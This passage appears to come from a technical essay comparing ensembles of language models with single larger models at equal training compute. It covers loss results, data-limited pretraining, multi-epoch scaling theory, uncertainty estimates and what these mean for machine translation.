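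In their measurements on ordinary web text, most ensembles still had a higher loss than the larger model, but the gap generally shrank as the models grew. An ensemble of three character models with 6.5 million weights each had a loss of 0.918 nats per byte, compared with 0.859 for a single model with 21.4 million weights trained on the same text. An ensemble of three models with 50.7 million weights each had a loss of 0.795, compared with 0.764 for a single model with 170 million. The gap fell from 0.058 to 0.031, and in both cases the single model had about a tenth more weights than the three members together.

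Many ensembles beat single models on specialized text such as chess games, where the spread is larger. This may matter for translation models used in unfamiliar domains, although the experiment measured only loss on existing text.

### A measured pair

One of their comparisons shows how much the choice of single model matters. They took two DataDecide models with 371 million weights each, trained on 29.5 billion tokens of C4, and combined them with the geometric average. They chose the models before evaluating them, and compared the pair with two single models from the same family:

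| | Weights (millions) | Training tokens (billions) | Training compute relative to the pair | Loss (nats per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 2 × 371 | 29.5 | 1 | 0.5594 |
| Same-data model | 759 | 29.5 | 1.02 | 0.5650 |
| Model trained on more data | 598 | 36.7 | 1.00 | 0.5594 |

The pair beat the same-data model by 0.0056 nats per byte (95% interval 0.0035 to 0.0077). Over a 120-byte sentence, that gain roughly doubles the probability of the text. Neither member alone beat the larger model, so the advantage came from combining them.

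The pair's advantage over the model trained on more data was 0.02 thousandths of a nat, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.4, which is a tie. That model has about four-fifths as many weights as the pair, so it takes less compute per generated token. If the two predict equally well, the single model is the better choice for a team that cares only about the loss.

The larger model in the last row isn't exactly the balanced one from the derivation, which would have about 525 million weights and 41.7 billion training tokens. More importantly, the intervals cover variation between texts for these particular models, but not the variation from training them again with other seeds. The models were also at different stages of their learning-rate schedules, and nobody had tuned the single models for these budgets. The result is a useful example, but it isn't enough to locate the crossover.

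### When there is no more data

The more-data model assumes that more good text is available. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite case in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They fixed the training set at 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute.

With ordinary settings, both extra passes over the data and extra weights eventually made the model worse, and the best loss was 3.75. The main cause was too little regularization. After they tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes for each size, the loss fell steadily as the model grew. The best weight decay was up to 32 times the usual value. The fitted loss was

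$$3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

with $N$ in billions of weights. Even an infinitely large model of this kind would therefore not get below about 3.43.

They then averaged the log-probabilities of several independently trained models with 300 million weights each. Three of them already had a lower loss than 3.43, and the loss kept falling with more members. The table gives the estimated limits:

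| What grows without limit | Estimated loss limit |
|---|---|
| The size of one model | 3.43 |
| The number of 300-million-weight members, with settings tuned for one model | 3.34 |
| The number of 300-million-weight members, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Both the number of members and their size | 3.17 |

These limits are extrapolations, but results from a trained ensemble support the ranking. Its five models, with 1.4 billion weights each, together did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much data, compared with an estimated 2.29 times for an infinitely large single model.

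A fair comparison has to tune the single large model and the ensemble separately. With too little regularization, the large model looks worse than it should. The ensemble's best settings also differ from those for one model. Kim and colleagues got the best limits when the members trained for twice as many passes with half the weight decay. Each member then fits the training data too closely, but averaging removes part of the resulting error.

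The limit for an ensemble of 150-million-weight models was worse than 3.43, so splitting the budget among models that are too small can give worse results than using one large model.

Matching total weights also doesn't always match training compute here. The best 300-million-weight model trained for 16 passes over the data and the best 600-million-weight model for eight, so training two of the smaller models takes about twice as much compute as training the larger one. Using the extra compute to train the larger model for longer wouldn't have helped, however, because more than eight passes made it worse.

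Kim and colleagues explain the gain with a theory that the data contain several features, each sufficient for most predictions. Under this theory, one training run tends to learn only some of the features, while separate runs learn different ones. They also found that training ten models jointly, as one large network, improved the loss by only 0.02 over a single model. This fits the theory and suggests that separate training matters more than the extra weights.

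An ensemble's extra decoding compute isn't always necessary either. They generated text from an ensemble of eight and trained one new 300-million-weight model on a mixture of that text and the original data. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of the same size. As with the distilled translators described earlier, a single student can keep most of the gain in quality but not the disagreement between members.

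The result changes somewhat when the ensemble members start from the same pretrained model. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-weight language model on four billion tokens of mathematical text. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 35.8% for one model, 38.8% for an ensemble of two and 40.6% for an ensemble of eight. Averaging the weights of the separately trained models into a single model worked slightly better than the ensemble, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than one member. Weight averaging gave nearly random answers for models trained from scratch. A study of fine-tuned translators should therefore include a weight-averaged model among its baselines.

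### The winner depends on the allowed sizes

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) studied the same situation in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, using up to 100 million tokens of web text. In experiments that varied the amount of data, single models reached their lowest validation loss after about 9 to 14 passes and then got worse. An ensemble of four models with 85 million weights each had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than one model with twice the width and about the same total number of weights. Each approach had a budget of 40 passes over the data, and the comparison uses the lowest loss each reached within that budget.

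That is a large gain, but the baseline is probably weak. These models were trained without weight decay and at a constant learning rate. Kim and colleagues found that large models trained on repeated data need much more weight decay than usual, so a better-regularized single model might have narrowed the gap.

Their theory explains why repeated data favours averaging. For a simplified model with random features, the squared error of an ensemble with $M$ members is

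$$C_{\text{shared}} + \frac{C_{\text{one}} - C_{\text{shared}}}{M}$$

Here $C_{\text{one}}$ is the average squared error of one member, and $C_{\text{shared}}$ is the average product of two different members' errors on the same input. If $C_{\text{one}}$ is 1.0 and $C_{\text{shared}}$ is 0.6, four members have an error of 0.7, and an unlimited number would have 0.6. In the case they analyze most closely, with as many weights per member as training examples and no noise in the labels, $C_{\text{shared}}$ stays bounded during long training while the differences between members keep growing. Averaging reduces the error from these differences, so an ensemble can usefully train for longer than a single model. They saw the same effect in language models, where the best number of training passes grew roughly as $M^{0.27}$.

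The theory also describes how to divide extra compute between more members and longer training, which depends on how the signal that the model has to learn is distributed over its features. With 100 times as much compute, the best plan could be ten times as many members trained ten times as long, or about 16 times as many trained about six times as long. In another case, the best training time stops growing, so all the extra compute should go to more members. These rules keep the size of each member fixed, so they don't cover when a larger model would be better.

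Yang and colleagues compare the two options in simulations with 256 training examples. When a single model's width is limited to 256, the number of examples, widening a model of width 128 works better at small budgets, and ensembling models of width 128 works better at large ones. When a single model can be up to 4,096 wide, 16 times the number of examples, the widest one beats ensembles of up to 32 models of width 256. An ensemble of the widest models does better still.

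A study can favour the ensemble if it caps the size of the single model, or favour the single model if it caps the number of ensemble members. Researchers should base both limits on a real constraint, such as the memory of the machine that serves the model, and report them.

Some ways of spending a fixed budget fall between an ensemble and one model. *q0* (2026) presents a method that turns many passes over the same data into a population of different models. The method matched a strong ensemble baseline with far fewer passes, and its best configuration changed with the budget. Comparing only a single model with fully independent runs can miss such options.

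Many translation tasks resemble the fixed-data case. The largest translator in the Daheim experiments already repeated its training data up to 20 times, and there may be little more text to add for a pair such as English and Bemba. For such tasks, the same-data model with its regularization retuned is the more relevant baseline. An ensemble would plausibly win here, but the evidence comes from next-token loss and a few benchmarks with fixed answers, and none of these studies tested translation.

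### Lower loss and better uncertainty estimates

A larger model can have a lower loss than an ensemble without giving a better uncertainty estimate, because its probabilities alone can't separate real ambiguity from gaps in what it has learned. Disagreement among an ensemble's members can reveal some of those gaps, even if the ensemble's loss is higher.

An ensemble can also have a lower loss mainly because averaging corrects its overconfident members, and then its disagreement may be a poor guide to which outputs are wrong. Kim and colleagues and Yang and colleagues measured how well the models predict, not how well they detect their own errors. The pair of models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured ties with a single model on loss and also provides a spread for each context. In their larger public models, they found that spread predicted errors better than entropy when both scores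 came from models of the same size, but they didn't compare the spread of two small models with the entropy of one larger model at the same budget.

Comparing several models with one larger model would need separate measurements of translation quality, for example with COMET, and of how well each system's uncertainty score ranks bad translations above good ones and unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. The single model should also get its best available uncertainty score, such as the probability of its output divided by length, or the similarity among its sampled candidates.

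None of these studies draws models from a weight posterior, so they don't show how a posterior would compare with a larger model. The budget also differs because drawing models from a posterior adds decoding compute but almost no training compute. A single model with the decoding compute of $M$ draws would have about $M$ times as many weights and take about $M$ times as much compute to train on the same data. At equal training compute, the posterior is therefore compared with a single model of the same size, as in the Daheim experiments. For a heavily used translation model, extra training adds little to the total compute, so the posterior also has to be compared with the larger model.

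A weight-space posterior beats the larger model under the same condition as an ensemble, with the posterior's draws as the members. The spread of the draws has to exceed the difference between their average loss and the larger model's loss. Testing this requires training the larger model and measuring the draws' spread and average loss.
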